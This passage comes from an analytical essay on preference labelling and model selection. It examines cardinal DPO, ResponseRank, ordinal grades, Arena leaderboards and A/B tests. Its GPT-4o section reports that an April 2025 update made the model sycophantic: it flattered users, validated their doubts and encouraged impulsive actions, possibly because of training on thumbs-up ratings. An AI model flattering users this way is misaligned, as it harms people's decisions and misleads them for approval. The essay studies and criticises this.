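This gives a common scale if she can reason accurately about small probabilities. If she treats 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 as equally unlikely, her answers could be wrong by a factor of two. Using intermediate improvements would avoid these small probabilities, but each extra step adds error. Questions about lotteries over responses to a single prompt are easier to answer, but they don't reveal how the strength of her preferences compares across prompts.

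Another method is to give the labeller 100 points to spread over ten improvements on different prompts. This makes her weigh the improvements against each other, but the scale holds only within that group of ten. Fixing a typo might get 40 points in a group of trivial corrections and none in a group of serious ones. Including the same reference improvement in every group would link the scales, provided it always gets some points. If she can give only whole points, she also can't report a ratio of 500 to 1.

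Whitfill and Slocum leave lotteries and fixed budgets to future work, although a caption in their paper describes the amounts as coming from a fixed total budget. Some of their labels value everything relative to a reference improvement. This avoids the effect of income differences and the need to divide up points, but the labeller must still judge whether one correction is, say, 50 times as valuable as another.

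### Response times and agreement

Developers can also look for signs of strength that annotators don't report deliberately. People often choose faster when their preference is stronger. But some people are faster than others, and some texts take longer to read, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within similar groups, such as the labels from one annotator. They rank each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to score the two responses further apart in the faster ones.

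In tests with simulated response times, this method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. The simulations assumed that response time depends only on the reward gap, noise and differences in speed between groups. A real labeller may spot a misspelling in two seconds and need a minute to check a dose, so the method would rank the spelling correction as more valuable.

Grouping the comparisons by difficulty would reduce this problem, but then the developer would no longer compare easy prompts with difficult ones, and would learn nothing about their relative importance.

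Kaufmann and colleagues also use agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong their preferences are. But agreement saturates, just as one person's repeated choices do, and it can be low because annotators have strong but opposite preferences.

| Method | Does it give a common scale across prompts? |
|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Yes, if any exaggeration is uniform and the amounts reflect the developer's stakes |
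| Value relative to a reference improvement | Yes, if labellers can judge large ratios |
| Ratings of single responses | Not usually, because raters judge quality by the standards of each prompt |
| "Slightly better" or "much better" | Only if the words mean the same amount on every prompt |
| Lotteries over responses to one prompt | No |
| Lotteries over improvements on different prompts | Yes, if labellers handle small probabilities accurately |
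| Points spread over several prompts | Within each group, and between groups that share a reference improvement |
| Response times | No, because they also depend on how hard the responses are to judge |
| Agreement between annotators | No |

A developer can test whether a labeller's amounts form a common scale. If she prices one correction at $5 and two others at $2 each, she should prefer a model with the first correction to a model with the other two. If her choices often contradict her amounts in this way, the developer can't add them up across prompts, even if she gives the same amounts each time she is asked.

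## Training experiments with strength-of-preference labels

Training on the amounts labellers state may produce a better model than training only on which response each labeller preferred, even if those amounts are noisy. Whitfill and Slocum tested this in three experiments, using a version of DPO with the stated amounts as training targets.

### Cardinal DPO

DPO treats the trained model's probabilities as a reward. If a labeller prefers y′ to y, the implied reward gap is

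g = β log(π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The gap is zero before training, and it grows as the model becomes more likely to give y′ relative to y. If w is the labeller's willingness to pay for y′ instead of y, the losses on this pair are:

- DPO: −log σ(g)
- cardinal DPO: (g − w)²

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO as predicting a label of +1 or −1, so the DPO loss does not include w. DPO also uses the same β for every pair. *MixDPO* (2026) criticises this for treating all annotations as equally decisive.

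The table compares the two losses on improvements worth 0.2 and 4. Each number is the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly training pushes the gap up, or down if the number is negative.

| Gap so far | DPO, either improvement | Cardinal DPO, w = 0.2 | Cardinal DPO, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −3.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −7.6 | 0 |

At the start of training, DPO pushes equally hard on both improvements, while cardinal DPO pushes 20 times harder on the one worth 4. Cardinal DPO stops widening a gap once it reaches the stated amount, whereas DPO never quite stops. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that DPO can keep widening gaps when the labels hardly conflict.

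Whitfill and Slocum point out that an earlier method, REBEL, uses the same regression but takes its targets from a reward model fitted to ordinary choices. They take the targets from people instead.

Their guarantee for willingness-to-pay labels applies to fitting a reward and then maximising it. Cardinal DPO produces the same model under the conditions Rafailov and colleagues assumed for DPO, including that the network can represent the best model. A network that can't may do worse. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, three responses are worth 2, 3 and 1, and nearly all the comparisons are between the responses worth 2 and 1. Suppose the labeller correctly prices that difference at 1. With β = 1, cardinal DPO fits her amount exactly by setting the model's one adjustable number, θ, to 1. The average reward then falls from 2 to about 1.85, because raising θ also makes the response worth 3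 less likely. Maximising the average reward would have lowered θ.

Cardinal DPO minimises squared errors in the preference gaps rather than lost value, so even perfectly accurate strength-of-preference labels don't guarantee that a network with limited capacity will make good trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum used cardinal DPO in all three experiments because it needs less computation than training a reward model and then maximising its scores.

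### Adding amounts against counting wins

In the first experiment, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, which made it practical to judge whole models. For each prompt, they chose the better response and said what the improvement was worth. They also said which model they preferred.

Whitfill and Slocum then used DPO and cardinal DPO separately to choose a mixture of the two models, starting from an equal mixture. They counted a method as right if it put more than half the weight on the model the labeller preferred.

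The only thing to adjust is the weight, so no neural network is involved. If each model always gives the same response to a prompt, the problem can be solved by hand. Changing the weight changes the implied gap by the same amount on all three prompts. DPO therefore gives more weight to the model that wins more prompts, and cardinal DPO gives more weight to the model with the larger total of stated amounts. In the example of the dangerous medical error, DPO with β = 1 would put a third of the weight on model A, which wins one prompt in three, while cardinal DPO would put nearly all of it on A.

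The experiment tests whether adding up three amounts predicts a person's choice of model better than counting wins does. It is the only direct test of model-level preference among the three experiments, because no one states a preference between models in the other two.

| | All 401 cases | The 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal DPO right | 90.27% | 91.67% |
| DPO right | 83.29% | 33.33% |

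The difference over all cases is 6.98 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.44. The percentages for the 48 disagreements add up to more than 100% because a method also counts as right when the labeller finds the models equally good. Cardinal DPO counted as right in 44 of these cases and DPO in 16, so both must have counted as right in 12. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

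If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 4 would happen about twice in a million tries. The cases aren't fully independent, since a small group of labellers supplied them. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

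A more serious doubt is that Whitfill and Slocum mention "cross-labeling" but don't explain it, so it's unclear whether the amounts predicted the choices of the people who gave them or of other people. If the same person priced three improvements and then chose between the models, she may have chosen by adding up her own amounts. Her choice would then not show that the amounts reflect what she wants from a model.

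The benefit may not be as large for models that differ on many prompts. With only three prompts, one model can easily win the most valuable one by chance and lose the other two. But if a model wins 55% of 10,000 prompts, and the size of an improvement is unrelated to which model makes it, that model will almost always have the larger total improvement too. With this many prompts, accounting for the size of improvements changes which model is chosen only when one model's wins are systematically more valuable, for instance because it is better on facts and its rival is better on style.

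### Training on simulated amounts

The second experiment trained real networks on simulated labels. Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and scored each response with an existing reward model they had further trained on CardinalPrefs. Cardinal DPO used the difference between the two scores, while DPO used only which score was higher. Both methods started from a version of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and adjusted a small set of added weights in one pass through the data.

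The same reward model then scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts. Cardinal DPO improved the average score over the starting model by 50% more than DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that Cardinal DPO would still outperform DPO with a tenth as much data, but these figures only support that conclusion for a seventh as much.

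They also checked how well each model's implied rewards ranked 1,000 held-out pairs. The methods did about equally well on pairs with close scores. Cardinal DPO did better on pairs with a medium difference, and better still on pairs with a large one, as we would expect if it prioritizes the most valuable improvements.

This experiment does test the choice of model, but for a simulated developer whose preference is defined as the average of these scores. The labels are perfect for her because they contain no noise, use the same scale on every prompt, and come from the reward model that later scores the results. The experiment therefore shows that training can make good use of correct strength-of-preference labels, but it doesn't test whether people can provide them.

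The labels also put DPO at a disadvantage. The simulated labeller never made a mistake, so DPO could not infer the sizes of the differences from how often the labeller chose each response.

Cardinal DPO may also have learned to exploit errors in the reward model, since it trained directly on the reward model's scores. Evaluating the responses with a different scorer or human raters could have checked for this. Using the same β doesn't ensure that both methods move equally far from the starting model, so it would also help to know how far each one moved. If cardinal DPO moved further, part of its advantage may come from stronger training, which DPO could match with a smaller β.

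### Training on labellers' amounts

The third experiment repeated the training with the human labels in CardinalPrefs. No one judged each resulting model as a whole, so Whitfill and Slocum relied on several indirect measures.

| | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
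| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference from 1 to 10 and sorted the pairs into substance and style. Whitfill and Slocum label the first five measures "Outputs Preferred Response", but these measures show whether the model's implied rewards rank two stored responses correctly, not what the model writes.

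As the theory predicts, the two methods rank about the same number of pairs correctly, but cardinal DPO does better on the pairs that matter more and worse on style. However, both methods' overall accuracies are close to the 50% expected from chance, and on the pairs that differ in substance both do worse than chance. Labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time, so a well-trained model should do much better. The DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum used to illustrate trade-offs ranked 73 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, though the data may have been different. It's hard to conclude much about priorities from two models that had learned so little about which response people prefer.

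The result for style may be based on very few pairs. The percentages match 6 out of 9 and 5 out of 9, so a single pair could account for the whole difference, although a larger number of pairs that is a multiple of nine could give the same percentages.

The results also change sharply with β.

| β | DPO, unweighted | Cardinal DPO, unweighted | DPO, weighted by willingness to pay | Cardinal DPO, weighted by willingness to pay |
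|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum call this robust, and cardinal DPO never scores below the other method in the table. But raising β from 0.01 to 0.25 lowers cardinal DPO's unweighted accuracy by 31 points, far more than the difference between the methods at β = 0.1. Both methods score 34% at β = 0.25, so reversing all their rankings would give 66%. Training on people's choices shouldn't make a model systematically wrong about similar choices. A small or unusual test set or a fault in the evaluation could explain this.

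The table also doesn't fit the explanation that cardinal DPO gets more of the important pairs right but no more pairs right overall. At β = 0.01, it does get more pairs right overall, by 15 points. Whitfill and Slocum also write that they chose β = 0.1 over 0.01 because the higher value improved performance, but cardinal DPO does much better at 0.01 on every measure in this comparison.

β matters so much partly because it sets how far the model must move to reach a stated amount. To produce a gap of 1, the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has to change by 4 when β = 0.25 and by 100 when β = 0.01. With the smaller β, most gaps probably remain far below their targets throughout training. DPO then pushes on every pair about equally, while Cardinal DPO mostly pushes on each pair in proportion to w, so the stated amounts act as weights on the comparisons rather than as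 targets for the gaps.

On Arena-Hard, an automated judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4's on 500 difficult prompts. Cardinal DPO won about 55% more often than DPO, but DPO won so rarely that the difference is only about 10 prompts, or roughly one and a half standard errors if the prompts are treated as independent. On TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, three tests with right answers, the methods scored within half a point of each other.

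Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for this experiment because, they say, benchmark scores aren't suited to significance tests. But accuracies and win rates have standard errors, and the researchers could have repeated the training runs, which each took about five hours on one processor. The amounts also come from only five labellers, so a high score may partly reflect what those five people care about.

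The experiment tests the ranking of responses, and its weighted measures make some allowance for importance. To test the trained models directly, labellers could have compared the two models' own answers to 500 prompts and put a price on each difference. At a minute per prompt and $15 an hour, this would have cost only about $125 per labeller. Each labeller's totals would show which model she valued more, provided her prices are on a common scale.

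### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, ranks comparisons by response time within groups, such as one annotator's labels. It can also use other signals of preference strength. It adds an artificial item with a fixed score of zero to the end of each ranking.

A reward model then predicts a gap for each comparison, and training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible. The formula, known as Plackett–Luce, fills the ranking from the top. At each place, an item's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of its gap. Suppose an annotator's preference about a drug dose seems stronger than her preference about a caption. If the predicted gaps are 2 for the dose and 1 for the caption, the observed ranking has a probability of

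e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.49.

If the reward model swapped the two gaps, the probability would be about 0.22. The item with a score of zero penalises negative gaps, so the reward model also learns which response in each pair is better. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Unlike ordinary preference labels, these rankings compare improvements on different prompts, which is the information needed to choose a model. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, comparing the value of a poem with that of a piece of code "is not grounded". This matters less for choosing a model, because the developer only has to compare improvements in poems with improvements in code. ResponseRank can learn to do so from a group that contains both poem comparisons and code comparisons, if the signal reflects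 importance.

Kaufmann and colleagues measure whether a reward model has learned strengths with the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. It is 0 if the model has learned nothing about the sizes and 1 if it has learned them perfectly, whether or not the model ranks the pairs correctly.

In simulations with 50 noisy comparisons and annotators who worked at different speeds, the correlation was 0.53 for Bradley–Terry and 0.68 for ResponseRank, and accuracy on new choices rose from 76.9% to 80.8%. With a more realistic model of how people decide, the gains were smaller: correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.56 and accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. These simulations have no prompts, and any item can be compared with any other, so even Bradley–Terry can learn a good deal about the strength of preferences. They don't test trade-offs between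 prompts.

The experiments with human labels used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 30 reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each signal and tested them on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model can pick out good responses.

| Signal of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
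| Agreement between annotators | 55.6% |
| "Slight" or "clear" preference | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Agreement among annotators was the only signal that clearly helped. Annotators' own reports of strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response times did no better than a random order, and both did about 5 points worse than using no signal. Annotators in this dataset also had to justify their choices and rate other qualities, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. The times depended more on text length than on how strongly annotators agreed.

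With annotator agreement as the signal of preference strength, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, while Bradley–Terry used one, so ResponseRank needed about 2.8 times as many annotations in total. Using agreement this way is worthwhile only if a developer has already collected the annotations.

In the language experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues tested how accurately reward models rank responses, and left training a language model with these rewards to future work. They did train policies for three simulated robots and a simulated car, and scored them by the true reward. With noise-free labels, ResponseRank had the higher average final score on three of the four tasks. The largest relative gain was for a swimming robot, where ResponseRank averaged 168 against 21, but with a standard deviation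 of 145 over only five runs.

### Margins and graded labels

Developers have used graded labels such as "slightly better" for several years. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three earlier ways to include them in the Bradley–Terry loss:

- Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from the reward gap, with values such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the strongest preference to the weakest.
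- HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss on each pair by 3, 2 or 1.
- Other researchers treated the grades as probabilities, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%.

In each case, the developer chooses the numbers that determine how much the grades are worth relative to each other. With the probabilities above, the best-fitting gap is log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the strongest grade and 0.62 for the weakest, so one of the strongest improvements counts as much as almost five of the weakest. Multiplying the loss only makes training push harder on some pairs, without setting a target for the gap.

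*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025) gives a statistical reason to use probabilities. If two responses are equally good but the annotator has to choose one, the label adds noise that a "tie" option would avoid. In the paper's experiments, finer grades and a certain proportion of ties made reward models more accurate, but the experiments did not test choosing a language model.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data with ordinal regression, a standard method. Suppose the boundaries are at reward gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and at −0.5, −1.5 and −3 for preferences the other way. For a true gap of 2, the annotator says "significantly better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%. In the remaining 18% of cases, she calls the responses equal or prefers the worse one. Training adjusts the rewards and boundaries together to make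 the observed grades as probable as possible.

Learning the boundaries between grades avoids setting them arbitrarily, but the method still assumes that each grade covers the same range of gaps on every prompt. If annotators don't use a common scale, the method can't supply one.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of response pairs. Over the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, their best version averaged 71.1%, against 69.4% for multiplying the loss, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for probabilities, and it came first in 7. This is a modest improvement in ranking responses, and neither benchmark measures which language model a developer would prefer.

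They also tested whether the reward models could predict the grades themselves, on a seven-level scale. On 448 test pairs, their method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The other reward models, with boundaries fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Joint training therefore captures more about reported strength.

Their most striking figure is an 87% reduction in the average size of errors, from 3.83 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 0.50 with ordinal regression. The size of an error is the reward gap in favour of the worse response when a model ranks a RewardBench pair wrongly. But the two models' rewards may be in different units. Dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would cut its average error by 90% without changing any rankings. Ordinal regression also includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries, and so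 probably the rewards, small. Dividing each error by the model's typical reward gap would give a fairer comparison. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on units, also fell by 35%, from 433 to 282.

In another test, they shifted the strength labels in the training data by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They present this as robustness to annotators who use the scale differently. It also suggests that RewardBench scores hardly depend on accurate strength labels, so a good score is weak evidence that a reward model could make trade-offs between prompts.

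A developer who doubts her strength labels can combine them with ordinary choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines an estimate from choices with one from ratings, and proves that the result's error is at most twice the smaller of the two errors. If the errors are 0.10 for choices and 0.02 for ratings, the formula behind this result limits the combined error to about 0.033. If the ratings' error is 1 instead, the limit is about 0.18, so even bad ratings add a limited amount of error. But the weights that give these limits depend on the sizes of both errors, so a developer who has only her labellers' reports of how strong their preferences are would have to estimate how wrong those reports are.

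## Leaderboards and product tests: response votes used to choose models

Strength-of-preference labels are still used mostly in research. Public rankings such as Arena's use plain votes on responses instead, and developers such as OpenAI test new model versions on some users before release.

### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena shows visitors the names of the two models they compared only after they vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast once the names are visible don't count, and that people can vote as often as they like.

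Arena then removes votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes), votes from people with anomalous voting patterns, and votes on surplus copies of very common prompts (about 10%), according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The last filter stops repetitive prompts from dominating the ranking, but it can make the sample less representative of real use. If thousands of people ask the same question about a tax form, a developer who will serve those people should count all of their votes.

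The remaining votes go into a Bradley–Terry model with one score s for each language model, rather than one for each response:

P(A's response beats B's) = σ(s_A − s_B).

Arena chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable, then rescales them so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Its text ranking of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, the runner-up has 1,520 and the fifteenth model has 1,493 (Arena, 2026). With these scores, the leader should beat the runner-up 51% of the time and the fifteenth model 55% of the time.

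Some models appear in far more comparisons than others, so Arena gives less weight to votes on comparisons that come up often. But the weights don't depend on how much is at stake. In the three-prompt example, model B wins two votes out of three, so despite its dangerous medical error it would score 120 points above A, more than three times the gap between first and fifteenth place. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company has also ranked models automatically since July 2026, using reward models built on its users' preferences. This needs fewer new votes, but it can't add information about importance that the original votes lacked.

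Close scores make ranks uncertain, so LMArena, as the company was then called, began publishing a range of ranks for each model in November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank also counts the models whose intervals overlap its own. In the sample data analysed in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, OpenAI's o3 came fourth, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. One model's interval was entirely higher and at least seven others overlapped, so o3 could have been anywhere from second to ninth or lower. More votes would narrow that range, but they wouldn't correct for differences between the leaderboard's prompts and voters and the developer's own prompts and users.

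### Which prompts, and whose votes

In May 2026, Arena changed its mix of prompts by starting to count votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into comparisons. These chats tend to have longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. Arena corrected for two biases in the new votes, one towards the response on the left and the other towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Neither correction undoes the change in prompts, so a model that is good at coding could rise in the ranking even if no model improved and nobody's preferences changed.

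Arena also publishes rankings by category. Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth overall, 25 points behind the leader, but first in the creative-writing ranking from the same day (Arena, 2026), which uses about a sixth of the votes. A developer of a writing tool could reasonably follow the creative-writing ranking. Arena also has a category for medicine and healthcare and one for expert-level prompts, which make up only 5.5% of all prompts. But votes within a category still count equally, and a developer whose product covers several categories has to decide how much a win in each is worth.

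The French government's arena, compar:IA, has different voters. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that schools and universities use it widely. They expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. Science, technology and education account for 32% of prompt topics, and health for 3%. The paper describes the ranking as indicative, because it depends on the prompts, the users and who chooses to take part.

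Both arenas rank models by counting votes rather than people. Arena lets one person vote many times, and compar:IA doesn't require accounts. A model can therefore win most of the votes even if most people would prefer its rival, as in the voting paradoxes.

Hiding the models' names keeps reputation and advertising from influencing the votes, but it also keeps out what people have learned from experience. Someone who has caught a model inventing references over months of use can't take that into account if she doesn't know which model wrote the response.

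Developers also use Arena to test models before release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows them to test several anonymous variants, normally with at least 1,000 votes each. With 1,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and picks the top scorer, the winner's score will be about 17 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and fourth place in the November ranking. Arena deals with this inflation by marking the score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. But the developer has still selected for whatever wins votes, whether or not it makes the model more valuable.

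Llama 4 Maverick may be an example. In LMArena's sample data, released in July 2025, an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation scored slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the November 2026 ranking, Meta's public version is 260th and Gemini 2.5 Flash is 161st. But the earlier scores weren't adjusted for style, which may explain part of the difference.

### Correcting for style

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), introduced Arena's adjustment for style. They add a term to the formula:

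P(A's response beats B's) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · d),

where d is the difference in style between the two responses and γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. For length, d is the difference divided by the total, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. They also include headers, bold text and lists. The adjusted scores estimate how often each model would win if the two responses had the same length and formatting.

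When Arena adjusted its ranking for style in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect of the style features. But users get a model's style along with its content, and a clear layout may be part of what they value. In August 2025, Arena left its search ranking unadjusted by default because style had different effects there.

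*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined style in more detail, using 137,293 French-language compar:IA votes that picked a winner. Their main ranking covers 116 models. They reconstructed the text each voter had seen, then compared the two responses' formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, controlling for which models wrote them.

Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52.6%. The same increase in vocabulary variety, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, was associated with 16.8% higher odds, which would raise an even chance to 53.9%. Longer responses also won more often. Without controls for length and language, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher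 odds, because responses with more bold text also tend to be longer.

Small effects like these can move a model a long way when many models have similar scores. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On compar:IA's live ranking, which uses more recent data and adjusts only for length and formatting, the changes in July 2026 included these:

| Model | Rank without adjustment | Rank with adjustment |
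|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

A developer who picked the top model would choose a different one depending on whether the rankings were adjusted for formatting. Yet in the research data, this adjustment reversed the expected winner in only 5.3% of the comparisons people had voted on.

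Which ranking she should use depends on why formatting is associated with votes. Adjusting for formatting removes a bias if bold text sways voters who would otherwise have chosen the other answer, but it removes evidence of quality if better models also tend to organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because nobody varied the formatting while keeping the content fixed. The adjustment slightly lowered the rankings' agreement with all seven capability benchmarks they checked, but each difference could be due to chance. Closer agreement wouldn't have shown which ranking to use, since benchmarks don't usually weight questions by how much a wrong answer would harm a user.

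An experiment that added bold text to otherwise identical answers would show whether the bold text wins votes, but not how much it benefits readers. A patient who finds the dose faster because it is in bold may gain a lot, but casts one vote, the same as a reader who merely likes the look of the page and gains little.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they know more about a model, or those who continue a conversation may have different needs. Since 89% of the votes came after a single exchange, most voters had seen very little of either model.

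### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns some users to a new model and others to the old one, then compares the two groups. Participants bring their own prompts and may use the model for days, so they experience much more of it than someone who votes on one response. Because assignment is random, differences between the groups beyond chance come from the models. But the developer has to decide what to measure, and if she counts thumbs-up ratings, she is still judging the models by votes on responses.

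OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

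Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

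OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Any of these can favour a flattering model for a while. A user who asks whether to quit her job may be pleased to hear that her plan is brilliant, give the answer a thumbs-up and come back the next day. The test does not record the harm weeks later, when she has quit and has no income.

The case doesn't prove that user ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no experiment that tested the changes separately. It also gave no figures for the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell how clear the users' preference was. Perhaps most users did prefer the new model, and OpenAI withdrew it because it harmed a minority of users or the company's reputation. In that case, users and the developer would prefer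 different models, and measuring what users like more accurately wouldn't resolve the conflict.

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and introduce an optional trial phase in which some users could give feedback before release.

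Short tests also miss rare errors. Suppose the old model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 responses and the new one makes it twice as often. With a million responses from each, the developer would expect about 10 errors from the old model and 20 from the new one, a difference of less than two standard errors. She would also see only the errors that somebody recognised, and users who trust the answers may not recognise them.

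Longer tests that measure retention (how many people keep using a product) would capture some delayed effects, such as users leaving after repeated mistakes. But people may stay with a model because it is useful, because they depend on it, or because moving their saved conversations elsewhere is too much trouble. They may also send more messages because the first answer didn't solve the problem.

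Arena also measures behaviour across whole sessions. Since June 2026 it has ranked agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) partly by signs such as downloaded files, retries and user disapproval. Choosing the right measure is difficult here too. Until September, the steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well. Arena now counts the turns that a model gets right the first time.

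### Choices after extended use

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Unlike arena voters, many who complained had used GPT-4o for months and could judge it as a whole, including its warmth and how it handled long creative projects.

The protest shows that some people strongly preferred keeping GPT-4o to losing it, but not that most users did, since satisfied users had no reason to complain. Their preference for the model is also hard to separate from their reaction to how OpenAI replaced it. People lost a familiar product without warning, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 had seemed much less capable on the first day because of a fault in the system that chose between its versions.

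Arena's votes partly support the people who complained. In the November 2026 ranking, the GPT-4o version of March 2025 is 101st, above GPT-5 with high reasoning effort (113th) and GPT-5 Chat (126th). But these models are close together, and the March version may not be the one that OpenAI removed in August.

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that was hundreds of thousands of people. They were choosing between whole models after long experience, but the figure understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because free users couldn't select it and many subscribers probably never changed the default. The share may also have been low partly because some people came to prefer newer models. It doesn't show how much the remaining users cared about GPT-4o.

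Some arenas make a vote more like a choice of model. Scale AI's arena encourages users to switch to the model that won their vote (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025). A user who expects to continue with the winner has a reason to consider how it will handle her next question, although she has still seen little of its output.

Controlled studies of choices after weeks of use seem to be rare. Whitfill and Slocum asked people to choose between whole models, but those models differed on only three prompts. A developer could give 400 users two unnamed models for a month each, in random order, then ask which one they would keep and how much they would pay to avoid the other. If 55% chose the same model, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so she could be fairly confident that a majority preferred it. The amounts would show whether the minority had more at stake. She would still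 need separate tests for dangerous errors too rare for 400 people to encounter, and for flattery that they enjoyed throughout the trial.
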